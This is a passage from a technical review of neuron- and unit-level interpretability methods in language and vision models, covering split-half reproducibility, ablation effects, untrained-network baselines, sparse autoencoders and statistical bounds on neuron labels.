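| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner–noun | 68.91% | 22.05% | 8.23% |
| Subject–verb | 40.29% | 23.17% | 6.78% |
| Anaphor | 23.10% | 15.26% | 5.72% |

The figures in the first column partly reflect how similar the tests are. BLiMP's determiner–noun phenomena include versions with irregular nouns and versions with an added adjective, so the 68.91% figure comes close to comparing variants of one test. The second column is better evidence of something shared. At the other extreme, different phenomena involving quantifiers shared only 2.14% of their units, although each had highly reproducible units.

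No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, and the most general unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. Units might also respond to ungrammatical sentences because they are improbable, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since a unit that responded to anything unexpected should respond to violations of every rule.

To test this more directly, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced one noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd but still grammatical. The units selected for this contrast overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. Because this is lower than the overlap between types of agreement (15.26% to 23.17%), the researchers conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax.

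But the agreement units' 13.33% overlap with the units for odd word choices is also higher than their overlap with the units for other grammatical phenomena (5.72% to 8.23%). The comparison is imperfect because the sentences with odd word choices were drawn from all 67 phenomena, with 15 pairs from each, whereas each grammatical set covers a single phenomenon. Still, it suggests that some agreement units respond to unexpected words in general.

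### Units from one benchmark tested on another

The best way to answer the objection about surface cues is to use sentences from a different source. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units using three other benchmarks and compared them with the units selected using BLiMP, which is in effect a split grouped by source. All three benchmarks test subject–verb agreement, and one of them, SyntaxGym, also tests filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "what" belongs to a gap later in the sentence.

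The overlap with BLiMP was between 6% and 18% for subject–verb agreement, depending on the benchmark, and 5% for filler-gap dependencies. Chance overlap is 1%. The paper reports t = 2.92 and p = 0.0307, which matches a one-sided test on only these four averages.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 63% to 95% overlap between halves of one phenomenon, because they come from pairs of different phenomena. Within BLiMP, different subject–verb phenomena share 40% of their units and different filler-gap phenomena share 13%. Overlap across benchmarks is less than half of these within-BLiMP figures. Part of this drop is due to sampling error, since one of the benchmarks has only 40 sentence pairs.

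The overlap was 5 to 18 times chance, which a cue found only in BLiMP's templates could not produce. Some of the units must therefore respond to something the benchmarks share, and grammatical agreement is the obvious candidate. However, at least four-fifths of the units chosen on BLiMP were not chosen on the other benchmark. The test also covers only two of BLiMP's 12 categories, and the other ten were compared only across random halves of sentences from the same generator.

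Kryvosheieva and colleagues also looked for generalisation across languages. In Gemma, 10% of the agreement units for Russian were also agreement units for English, compared with 2% of those for Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammars tended to share more subject–verb agreement units (Spearman correlation 0.46). The evidence for this is much weaker than the published p-value of about 10⁻⁸³ implies, because it was calculated as if the 1,586 language pairs were independent, although each language appears in dozens of them.

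### Reproducibility and causal effect

A unit can respond reliably to a grammatical rule even if the model doesn't use that unit to apply the rule. To test whether the model used the units, Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected them using 500 sentence pairs, set them to zero, and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in another 500 pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 when the same number of random units were set to zero.

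Most of this came from two models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, whereas the other five lost 3.93 on average, and DeepSeek lost only 0.76. The advantage over random units also depends on the method:

| Units changed | Method | Loss for chosen units | Loss for random units | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
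| 5% | set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | set to the mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The last row uses the mean over all units in all layers, not each unit's own mean. This value is almost zero in five of the seven models, so the two methods should give nearly the same result there. The increase in loss for random units, from 1.68 to 5.82, probably comes from the other two models, GPT2-XL and Gemma, where setting arbitrary units to this value seems to be disruptive in itself.

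The choice of random units matters too. In separate searches of the attention and MLP module outputs, the units for subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement were concentrated in the final layers. If the damage from ablation depends on the layer, random units spread across the whole network are not a fair comparison. Drawing them from the same layers as the chosen units would fix this.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then found that phenomena with more reproducible units did not have larger ablation effects. Across the 67 phenomena, the correlation between two-fold overlap and the change in accuracy was 0.164 (p = 0.184). A loss of accuracy is a negative change, so the positive correlation means that phenomena with more reproducible units tended to lose slightly less. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.39, so any relationship in the expected direction is probably weak.

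Reproducibility may still matter to causal effects. All 67 overlaps were high, and a comparison that included phenomena with overlaps near 1% might have turned out differently. A model that already does poorly on a phenomenon also has little accuracy to lose on it. But above a certain level, a higher overlap evidently does not indicate that a model depends more on the units.

Units can be selected reproducibly even if ablating them does not reduce accuracy. They may carry information that no later layer uses, or later layers may also get the same information from many other units. This redundancy can also have the opposite result. If 5,000 interchangeable units all contribute to a judgement, the two halves of the stimuli may yield different sets of 1,000. The overlap would be low, yet ablating either set could reduce accuracy.

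### Theory-of-mind localizers

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, addressed the shortage of stimuli that had limited the earlier attempt. They used GPT-5 to write 1,400 new items, 100 per condition, modelled on materials from brain-imaging studies. The items form four localizers, which cover false beliefs and desires, communication such as irony, economic games, and moral intent.

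The game localizer controls wording unusually well because each story appears in both conditions. The story is followed by a statement about either what a player believes or how much money the player will have. A unit that responds to the story's vocabulary therefore cannot distinguish the conditions, although one that responds to the word "believes" in the final statement could.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used 10-fold cross-validation to test reproducibility in 20 models. They chose units using 90% of the stimuli, then used a t-test to check whether those units' activations differed between conditions on the remaining 10%. The moral-intent and game localizers passed in at least nine of ten folds, as did one that combined all four sets. The belief and communication localizers passed in at least eight. Stricter versions, in which a unit had to separate every target condition from every control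 condition, passed in only five to seven folds.

This test is weaker than measuring the overlap between halves. It shows that the chosen units, as a group, still respond differently on new stimuli, but different units could be chosen in each fold. Any two of the 90% samples share eight-ninths of their items, so the nine successful folds are far from independent replications. The t-test was also two-sided, so a set of units that reversed its preference on the new stimuli would still have passed. Requiring the same sign, as Bhalla and colleagues do for their clusters, would exclude such reversals.

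The effects of ablation again did not track how reproducibly the units were selected. Averaged over models and localizers, ablating the chosen units reduced performance on theory-of-mind tasks and tests of pragmatic language, such as understanding implied meaning. The reduction was credibly larger than from ablating control units, the units that responded least to the contrast, but the difference was small. On theory-of-mind tasks, ablating the chosen units had an effect of 0.25 on the statistical model's scale, 0.06 more than ablating the controls.

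When Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed the localizers separately, only the belief and game localizers had a larger effect than their controls. The moral-intent and combined localizers did not, although both were among the most reproducible. This matches the result for grammar, even though the stimuli, models and measure of reproducibility were different.

The name "theory-of-mind units" may also be inaccurate. Ablating the belief and game units reduced performance on entity tracking, or keeping track of what happens to objects, about as much as on social tasks. False-belief stories usually involve someone moving an object, so the units may help the model track objects as well as characters' mental states. No split of these stories could distinguish the two functions.

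### Overlap across whole tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of their response to a contrast. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of inputs with different correct answers. For instance, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The score of an MLP neuron on one pair is

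(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation shifts the model's preference between the two answers. A neuron needs both a different response to the two inputs and an influence on the output to score highly. This method, attribution patching, approximates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation without running a separate experiment for each neuron.

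Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all pairs in a task and took the top 0.1% of neurons in each of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The overlap between the sets for two tasks, measured as intersection over union, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. These figures correspond to roughly 23% and 6% of each set, the measure used in the syntax study. Two random sets would share 0.1%.

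They also tested whether the neurons chosen on one task mattered for another. The last two columns of the table give the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating neurons from that row's domain.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss in other domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
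| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference between the last two columns was significant for every domain except social reasoning (p = 0.074). Because the neurons came from a different task, this is a stricter test of generalisation than using new sentences for the same task.

The ablation method may partly explain the small losses in other domains. In the main experiment, Han and colleagues gave each ablated neuron the activation it would have had on an alternative version of the problem. Changing "86 + 15" to "86 + 16" should hardly affect a neuron that helps the model read the sentence, so the replacement would do little even if the neuron were essential. They repeated the experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with neurons set to zero. Ablating language neurons then lowered performance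 by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 points in other domains. The separation between domains remained, though the effect within the language domain was less than half as large as in the main experiment.

This looks very different from the result of AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models could no longer do any task presented in words after losing their language units. The contrasts used to select the units probably explain much of the difference. Comparing sentences with non-words can pick out any unit involved in processing normal text, whereas comparing "keys" with "key" picks out only the neurons that help choose between "are" and "is", which a model doesn't need for arithmetic.

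Tasks in the same domain might also share neurons because their prompts have similar wording or format. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity and compared the groups with the four domains. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, grouping by the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39, whereas grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. So vocabulary and topic do not fully account for the result. Format is harder to rule out, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and most arithmetic answers are numbers. Neurons that respond to the template or promote number words could be shared by several tasks in a domain without doing any physical or mathematical reasoning. Three of the social tasks also use two worked examples, so their overlap with the physical tasks would show roughly how much format contributes.

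The same analysis of GPT-2, which failed almost all of the reasoning tasks, found little structure beyond a division between language and everything else. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the domains do not come from the data or the method alone. But GPT-2 is also trained, and it is far smaller than the other six models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning.

The study has no split-half test within tasks, so the 12.9% is hard to interpret. If two halves of the same task overlapped by 80%, tasks in a domain would share only a small part of their reproducible neurons, whereas at 20% they would share most of them. Most tasks have about 1,000 pairs, which is enough data to run the test.

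## Untrained language models as a baseline, 2025 and 2026

A unit can pass a split-half test even in an untrained network. An untrained-network baseline checks for this, whereas the random units in the localizer studies came from trained networks.

### Why random units have preferences

A network with random weights still responds differently to "cat" and "hammer", and the difference is the same every time. If two sets of texts differ in vocabulary, length or position, a unit's activations will probably differ between them, and the difference will reappear in any other half of the data with the same contrast.

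For example, suppose each word's embedding (the vector that represents it at the network's input) has three numbers, and a unit has the random weights 0.6, −0.3 and 0.5. The unit's activation for a word is the weighted sum of that word's three numbers.

| Word | Embedding | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 1.0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.74 |
| horse | 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.72 |
| hammer | −0.2, 0.7, 0.3 | −0.18 |
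| saw | 0.1, 0.9, −0.5 | −0.46 |

The unit seems to respond more strongly to animals than to tools. If both halves contain sentences with these four words, and the researcher records the unit's activation at the word itself, this difference is identical in both halves.

Across many units of this kind, split-half reliability depends only on the embeddings. Let Δ_A be the average embedding of the animal words minus that of the tool words in half A, and let Δ_B be the same difference in half B. For a unit with weights w, the difference of means is w·Δ_A in half A and w·Δ_B in half B. If all weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean 0, the correlation between these two differences across units is the cosine of the angle between Δ_A and Δ_B. The correlation is 1 whenever both halves use the same words equally often, even if the embeddings are also random.

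The table below gives approximate results for 20 animal words and 20 tool words, each of which appears in many sentences. For the trained embeddings, we assume that the words in each list have enough in common to give the random units' true d values a standard deviation of 0.316, as in the earlier examples.

| Embeddings | Split | Reliability | Top 1% on A: average d on A | The same units: average d on B |
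| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Random | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Random | Grouped by word | 0 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Trained | Random | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Trained | Grouped by word | 0.33 | 1.46 | 0.49 |

Grouping by word removes the effect when the embeddings are random, but not when they are trained. With trained embeddings, the chosen units still average 0.49 on words that were not used to choose them. This is because trained embeddings already place animal words near one another, and the random weights in later layers preserve some of that arrangement. Researchers therefore cannot use a grouped split to determine whether the layers after the embeddings learned anything about animals.

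Random networks also respond to position, as the untrained GPT2-XL did in the brain-prediction studies, and they can do so even without GPT-2's position vectors. In a left-to-right model, attention with random weights is spread roughly evenly over the tokens so far, so its output is close to their average, which varies less as the number of tokens grows. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) derives this decline in variance for a randomly initialised transformer. If the tokens are independent, the standard deviation at position 20 is half that at position 5. A researcher who takes the absolute value of a random unit's activation at the last token could therefore find that the unit appears selective for short sentences.

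Neighbouring positions have similar activations because they average over mostly the same tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) found this pattern under several kinds of random initialisation, although the pattern does not identify positions perfectly.

### What each baseline preserves

Researchers can make an untrained network in several ways, which differ in how much of the trained model they keep.

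| Baseline | What it keeps | What the comparison tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh initialisation | Architecture and tokenizer | Whether training matters at all |
| First training checkpoint | The weights this model started from | How each unit changed during training |
| Random weights with matched mean and variance | The overall scale of each weight matrix | Whether more than the scale matters |
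| Permuted trained weights | Every value in each matrix, in random order | Whether the arrangement of the weights matters |
| Trained embeddings with random layers | What the model learned about individual tokens | Whether the later layers add anything |
| One re-initialised block | Everything the model learned outside that block | Whether the block contributes |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | All the information in the layer | Whether units differ from arbitrary directions |

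*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests the last two, among other alternatives. A rotation is especially relevant to claims about single units because it replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all the units in the layer. Any result that remains after the rotation is therefore a property of the layer as a whole. Bolukbasi and colleagues used random directions in BERT for a similar purpose.

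A freshly initialised model and the first checkpoint of a training run are statistically equivalent if they use the same initialisation method. A researcher can compare the checkpoint's units directly with those of the trained model, because unit 500 in the checkpoint, for example, became unit 500 in the trained model. However, each training run has only one first checkpoint.

A baseline needs more than one random network, however many units each network has. All the units in a layer receive the same random output from the layer below, so their scores are related, and a single network may have unusually many selective units by chance. The variation in scores within one network doesn't measure how much the result varies between networks, which requires repeating the test with other random seeds.

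### A baseline for single neurons

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, includes an untrained baseline for individual MLP neurons. The researchers ran several models on 3,000 passages in Tamil script, 1,000 in Tanglish (Tamil in Latin letters) and 2,000 in English. They called a neuron selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell in Tamil-script passages, and used the same rule for English.

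| Version of Gemma 4 E2B | Active neurons | Selective for Tamil script | Selective for English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 337,862 | 48,886 (14%) | 98,984 (29%) |
| Random weights | 337,920 | 8,352 (2.5%) | 160 (0.05%) |

Chance could account for much of the 2.5%. Tamil script makes up 54% of the corpus's tokens under Gemma's tokenizer. If each neuron's top 20 tokens were drawn independently from the corpus, about 1.5% of neurons would have at least 16 in Tamil script.

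The large gap between trained and random weights suggests that most of the selectivity depends on training. Number-selective units in vision networks, by contrast, were more common without training. But the comparison used one run, and it classified and counted the neurons on the same passages. The result may also depend on the criterion, because an untrained unit can easily have a higher average activation for one language, as in the word-list example, without having nearly all of its strongest activations in that language.

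### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The best-known random-transformer result concerns sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on residual-stream activations from Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of the models:

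- the trained model
- the first checkpoint, before any training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by normal noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- a control that kept the trained weights but replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise at each occurrence.

For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model read the passages that activated the feature most and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. The interpretability score is the AUROC of these judgements.

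The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed in larger ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. On several other measures, the two versions with matched means and variances also resembled the trained model more closely than the first checkpoint did. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because training changes the size of the weights, which is a reason to include a matched baseline.

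The control had trained weights but scored much worse than the random networks. Unlike them, it did not give the same word a consistent embedding. So consistent token identities seem to matter more for this score than trained layers.

The features support this explanation. One feature from layer 20 of a fully randomised model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A feature from layer 8 of the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. The "Stark" feature is easy to explain because it responds to a single token. The autoencoders had 64 features for every coordinate of the residual stream. The largest model therefore had 262,144 features, enough for about five for each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens.

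Heap and colleagues did find that the entropy of a feature's activation over different tokens separated the trained models from the random ones. Entropy is zero if all of the activation falls on one token, and three bits if it is divided equally among eight. It rose in the later layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the random models. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and high interpretability scores, meaning that these features responded to many tokens but still fitted a simple explanation.

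Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder's features reflect learned computation. They do not conclude that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models, and they cite two earlier comparisons in which training made a clear difference. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and in 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful features in trained chess models than in random ones. Chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, do not correspond to single tokens, which may be why random networks did worse in that comparison.

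These results do not show that the native units of a random transformer are equally easy to explain. An autoencoder's features are directions it learned from 100 million tokens of text, even when the transformer was untrained. A random MLP neuron mixes many tokens together, and no training has separated them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much the autoencoder's learning contributes. They used trained language models, but fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values or limited how far those parts could move from them. These restricted autoencoders had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Because the language models were trained in every case, the comparison cannot show whether a feature depends on the language model's training.

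### Dead salmons and explicit alternatives

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for multiple tests found voxels that seemed to respond to the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that if a method finds an explanation in a neural network that cannot contain the relevant mechanism, finding the same kind of explanation in a trained network is weak evidence.

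A correction for multiple tests solved the original problem, but it does not remove structure that a random network really has. The researchers therefore propose testing each finding against an explicit alternative, such as the hypothesis that an untrained network with the same architecture would give an equally good result. The analysis is run on B random networks, and the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

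With one random network, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 networks, and 100 networks allow a value of about 0.01.

The researchers tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained on a layer's activations. The first probe classified the sentiment of film reviews from the average activations in each layer of BERT. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies. A review's vocabulary indicates much of its sentiment, and a random network preserves information about vocabulary. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, so the result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

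For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The researchers stress that the other layers still contain information about parts of speech, much of which is already in the token embeddings. They argue that the relevant measure is how much the trained network improves on the random one.

The third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings and were clearly better than the random layers by that point. If the embeddings had been randomised too, the comparison could not have shown what the later layers added to the trained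 embeddings.

These experiments concern whole layers, but the test works equally well for units. The score could be the average held-out selectivity of the top 1% of units, chosen separately in each network.

The paper treats outperforming a random network as a weak test. Its main concern is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well, for instance when two pathways can each produce the same behaviour on their own, and this test does not help decide between them.

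### What the baseline tests

Structure in an untrained network may be real and useful. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network performs a basic computation when it preserves or amplifies sparse structure in its input. They also mention a 2024 study by Zhong and Andreas, in which transformers learned surprising algorithmic abilities when only their embeddings were trained, so the random layers must have been doing something useful.

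This reply is correct, but it only limits what the baseline can test. If a random unit's average activation is reliably higher for animal words, the unit is selective for those words by the definition used here. A researcher who wants to detect animal words can use it regardless of where the selectivity came from. The baseline is essential when someone claims that the model learned the distinction, or that training created a unit for it.

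Doing better than the untrained baseline does not show what a unit represents, because training can also widen the gap by making the unit more responsive to a template or a common word. Grouped splits and better controls are still needed to tell whether a unit responds to the concept or to its correlates. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, call the general difficulty an open problem. Comparing a trained model with its initialisation raises the question of which structures come from the input data, which from the model's processing, and which from the researchers' interpretation.

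Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should study how models develop during training, and give selective neurons as one example. Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that neurons selective for particular output classes harmed a network's performance, and in 2023 Ranadive and colleagues traced the selectivity to early training. Comparing the first and last checkpoints could show that training produced such neurons, but not that the finished network benefits from them. Checkpoints from the middle of training would show when the selectivity appeared, and ablating the neurons at each checkpoint would show whether they were useful at that point.

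### Reporting the comparison

The main result to report is the difference between trained and untrained held-out selectivity:

D = S_trained − average S_untrained

Researchers should test the trained and untrained networks with the same stimuli, grouped splits and rule for choosing units, but they have to apply that rule separately in each network. If they reuse the trained network's top unit numbers in the untrained network, they get an arbitrary selection of units, whose average selectivity will be close to zero however selective the untrained network's best units are.

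The uncertainty in D has two sources, the stimuli and the networks. To include the first, the researcher can resample whole groups of stimuli many times and recalculate D, using the same sample for every network and keeping repeated copies of a group in the same half. For the second, with R trained networks and B untrained ones, the standard error is

√(s_T² / R + s_U² / B)

where s_T and s_U are the standard deviations of S across trained and untrained networks.

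Suppose a trained model has a held-out d of 0.80, and 20 untrained networks average 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference, D, is 0.31. If none of the 20 reaches 0.80, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, even though the trained model is about six standard deviations above the untrained average. With only one trained model, s_T is unknown, so the result applies to that model and not to training in general.

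These numbers don't show that 0.49 of the model's selectivity came from the architecture and 0.31 from learning, because training may have erased the initial preferences and created new ones in other units. If the first checkpoint is available, correlating the units' selectivity before and after training shows how well the original preferences survived.

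## How many stimuli a neuron's label needs: bounds and bootstrap tests, 2025

Most of the tests so far start with a concept and look for units that respond to it. Labelling methods instead start with one neuron, score it against a list of candidate concepts, often more than a thousand, and name it after the best match. The best score is inflated, as it is for a unit picked from thousands, and a different set of stimuli might produce a different best match. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how large the error can be and proposed a bootstrap test of whether a label is stable.

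### A bound for every candidate at once

Yan and colleagues treat a neuron as a function f that maps each stimulus to an activation, and a concept as a function c that maps each stimulus to the probability that the concept is present. A similarity measure such as accuracy, AUROC or IoU compares the two functions. The true similarity is the value over the whole population of possible stimuli, and the value computed on a set of n stimuli is an estimate of it. The labelling method picks the concept with the highest estimated similarity.

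For one concept chosen in advance, standard results give a bound r(δ) that the estimate's error exceeds with probability at most δ. A search needs every estimate to be accurate, because one candidate that scores well by chance can produce a wrong label. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of |C| estimates fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. If each fails with probability at most δ/|C|, the sum is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates are within r(δ/|C|) of their true values.

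The chosen concept can then be at most 2r worse than the best one, because at worst the estimate for the best concept is too low by r and the estimate for the chosen one is too high by r.

Accuracy is the share of stimuli on which the neuron and the concept agree, after converting both to 0 or 1. Its error bound is

r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 stimuli and 95% confidence, ln(40,000) is 10.6 and r is 0.023. The number of concepts has little effect on r because it is inside a logarithm. With one concept r would be 0.014, and with 20,000 it would be 0.026. These figures are for a single neuron, and covering all 131,072 units of LLaMA-3-8B at once requires multiplying |C| by 131,072, which raises r to 0.033.

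A held-out half can give a tighter bound on the winner's score despite containing fewer stimuli. If a researcher searches for a label on 5,000 stimuli and measures only the winner on the other 5,000, the bound from the second half applies to only one concept, and r is 0.019. But the search is less reliable with fewer stimuli. The chosen concept could score up to 0.065 below the best one, compared with 0.046 after a search on all 10,000.

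### Rare concepts

The bound for AUROC comes from *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, by Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues. Replacing one stimulus changes accuracy by at most 1/n. But AUROC compares stimuli that have the concept with stimuli that don't. If only m stimuli have it, replacing one of them can change AUROC by as much as 1/m. The bound therefore uses nρ(1 − ρ) in place of n, where ρ is the share of stimuli with the concept. If 10 of 10,000 stimuli have it, the effective sample size is 9.99 and r is 0.73, which is too large to be informative for a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

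For IoU, the effective sample size is the number of stimuli that have the concept, activate the neuron, or both. The paper's notation defines these quantities as proportions, but the formula works only with counts. The table gives r for 1,000 concepts, 10,000 stimuli, and a neuron that is active on 5% of the stimuli.

| Share of stimuli with the concept | Accuracy | AUROC | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
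| 10% | 0.023 | 0.08 | 0.06–0.07 |
| 1% | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.09–0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.023 | 0.73 | 0.10 |

For the last IoU figure, the possible error is five times the highest possible score, because IoU cannot exceed 0.02 when a concept appears in 0.1% of the stimuli and the neuron is active on 5%. If the neuron is active on only 0.1% of the stimuli, r rises to between 0.51 and 0.73.

A label for a rare concept needs more examples of that concept. Reducing the AUROC bound to 0.05 takes about 2,100 examples, or 2.1 million stimuli if one in a thousand has the concept. AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio between the classes, so a researcher can deliberately add examples. If the classes are equal in size, about 8,500 stimuli are enough. Adding examples changes what accuracy and IoU measure, because both depend on the ratio.

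These bounds hold for any distribution of activations and are usually pessimistic. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a concept appeared in 0.1% of the stimuli, and the neuron was active on 90% of those and on 5% of stimuli overall. With ten examples of such a concept, the error in AUROC would be about 0.1 or less in at least 95% of samples, whereas the bound for a single concept is 0.43. AUROC performed much better on neurons in the final layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, than in the simulations, although each class made up only about one image in a thousand. Yan and colleagues suspect this is because such neurons separate their own class unusually well. A bound of 0.73 therefore guarantees almost nothing about the estimate's accuracy, but the actual error may be much smaller.

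### Why accuracy is a poor choice

Accuracy had the smallest error in all the main simulations, but for rare concepts this is because it barely changes from one concept to another. If two concepts each appear in 0.1% of the stimuli, they can disagree on at most 0.2%, so their accuracies differ by at most 0.002. The bound of 0.023 is more than ten times that. In the rare-concept simulation, the true concept has an accuracy of 0.9508, and a label that applies to no stimuli has an accuracy of 0.9500.

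Accuracy also failed both labelling-error tests by Oikarinen and colleagues described earlier. A measure passed only if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. The table shows the share of real neurons for which the score fell by more than this amount, averaged over vision and language models.

| Measure | After deleting labels | After adding labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
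| AUROC | 53% | 99.99% |
| IoU | 94% | 99.8% |

For a neuron that perfectly matches a concept present in 0.1% of the stimuli, deleting half the concept's labels lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995. Oikarinen and colleagues traced most failures to this kind of imbalance. When the concept appeared in more than 10% of the inputs, nearly all the measures could detect added labels.

They also checked how well each measure distinguished correct from incorrect labels for neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's last layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Pearson correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81, AUROC 0.76 and accuracy 0.72. Correlation uses the neuron's full range of activations, which probably gives it an advantage over IoU.

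Researchers have to compare a measure's sampling error with the differences between candidates' scores. Yan and colleagues suggest switching from AUROC to another measure when a concept is rare, but switching to accuracy would only hide the problem.

### The bootstrap prediction set

To test stability, Yan and colleagues use a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the existing one:

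1. Draw n stimuli at random from the set of n, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the labelling method on this resample and record the label.
3. Repeat K times and count how often each label wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a prediction set S until together they account for at least t of the K wins.

A neuron gets a larger set of candidate labels when several are close than when one dominates. The procedure takes fairly little extra compute because the network processes the stimuli only once. In one test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

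The main experiment compared two labelling methods on ResNet-50, with K = 100 and t = 95. Network Dissection compares the parts of an image that activate a neuron with the parts that people labelled as showing a concept. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate how well each candidate word fits each image. Network Dissection's labels were more stable and more concrete, while CLIP-Dissect's included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues think information about location within the image may make Network Dissection more stable.

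But the advantage did not extend to every network. Their further comparison included ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network.

| Network | Top label's share of wins: Network Dissection | Top label's share of wins: CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed for 90% of wins: Network Dissection | Labels needed for 90% of wins: CLIP-Dissect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
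| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

The reversal on ConvNeXt-Base suggests that stability depends on the combination of method and network. It also depends on the candidate list: if the list contains both "sign" and "signage", each may win some of the time, which lowers stability even though either would be a good label. Stability is not evidence that the labels are correct, since a method that gave every neuron the same name would score 100%.

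### Resamples and halves

A bootstrap resample is as large as the original stimulus set but contains only about 63% of its distinct stimuli. About 63% of the distinct stimuli in one resample also appear in another, whereas the two halves of a split share none.

This overlap affects how to interpret the agreement. In the notation of the Spearman–Brown derivation, the true scores have variance T, and the errors have variance E on a half and E/2 on the full set. Each resample starts from the full set's scores, including their errors, and adds new error with a variance of roughly E/2.

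| Scores compared | Expected correlation across units | If no unit is selective (T = 0) | If T = E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two halves | T / (T + E) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two bootstrap resamples | (T + E/2) / (T + E) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Two independent full-size sets | T / (T + E/2) | 0 | 0.67 |

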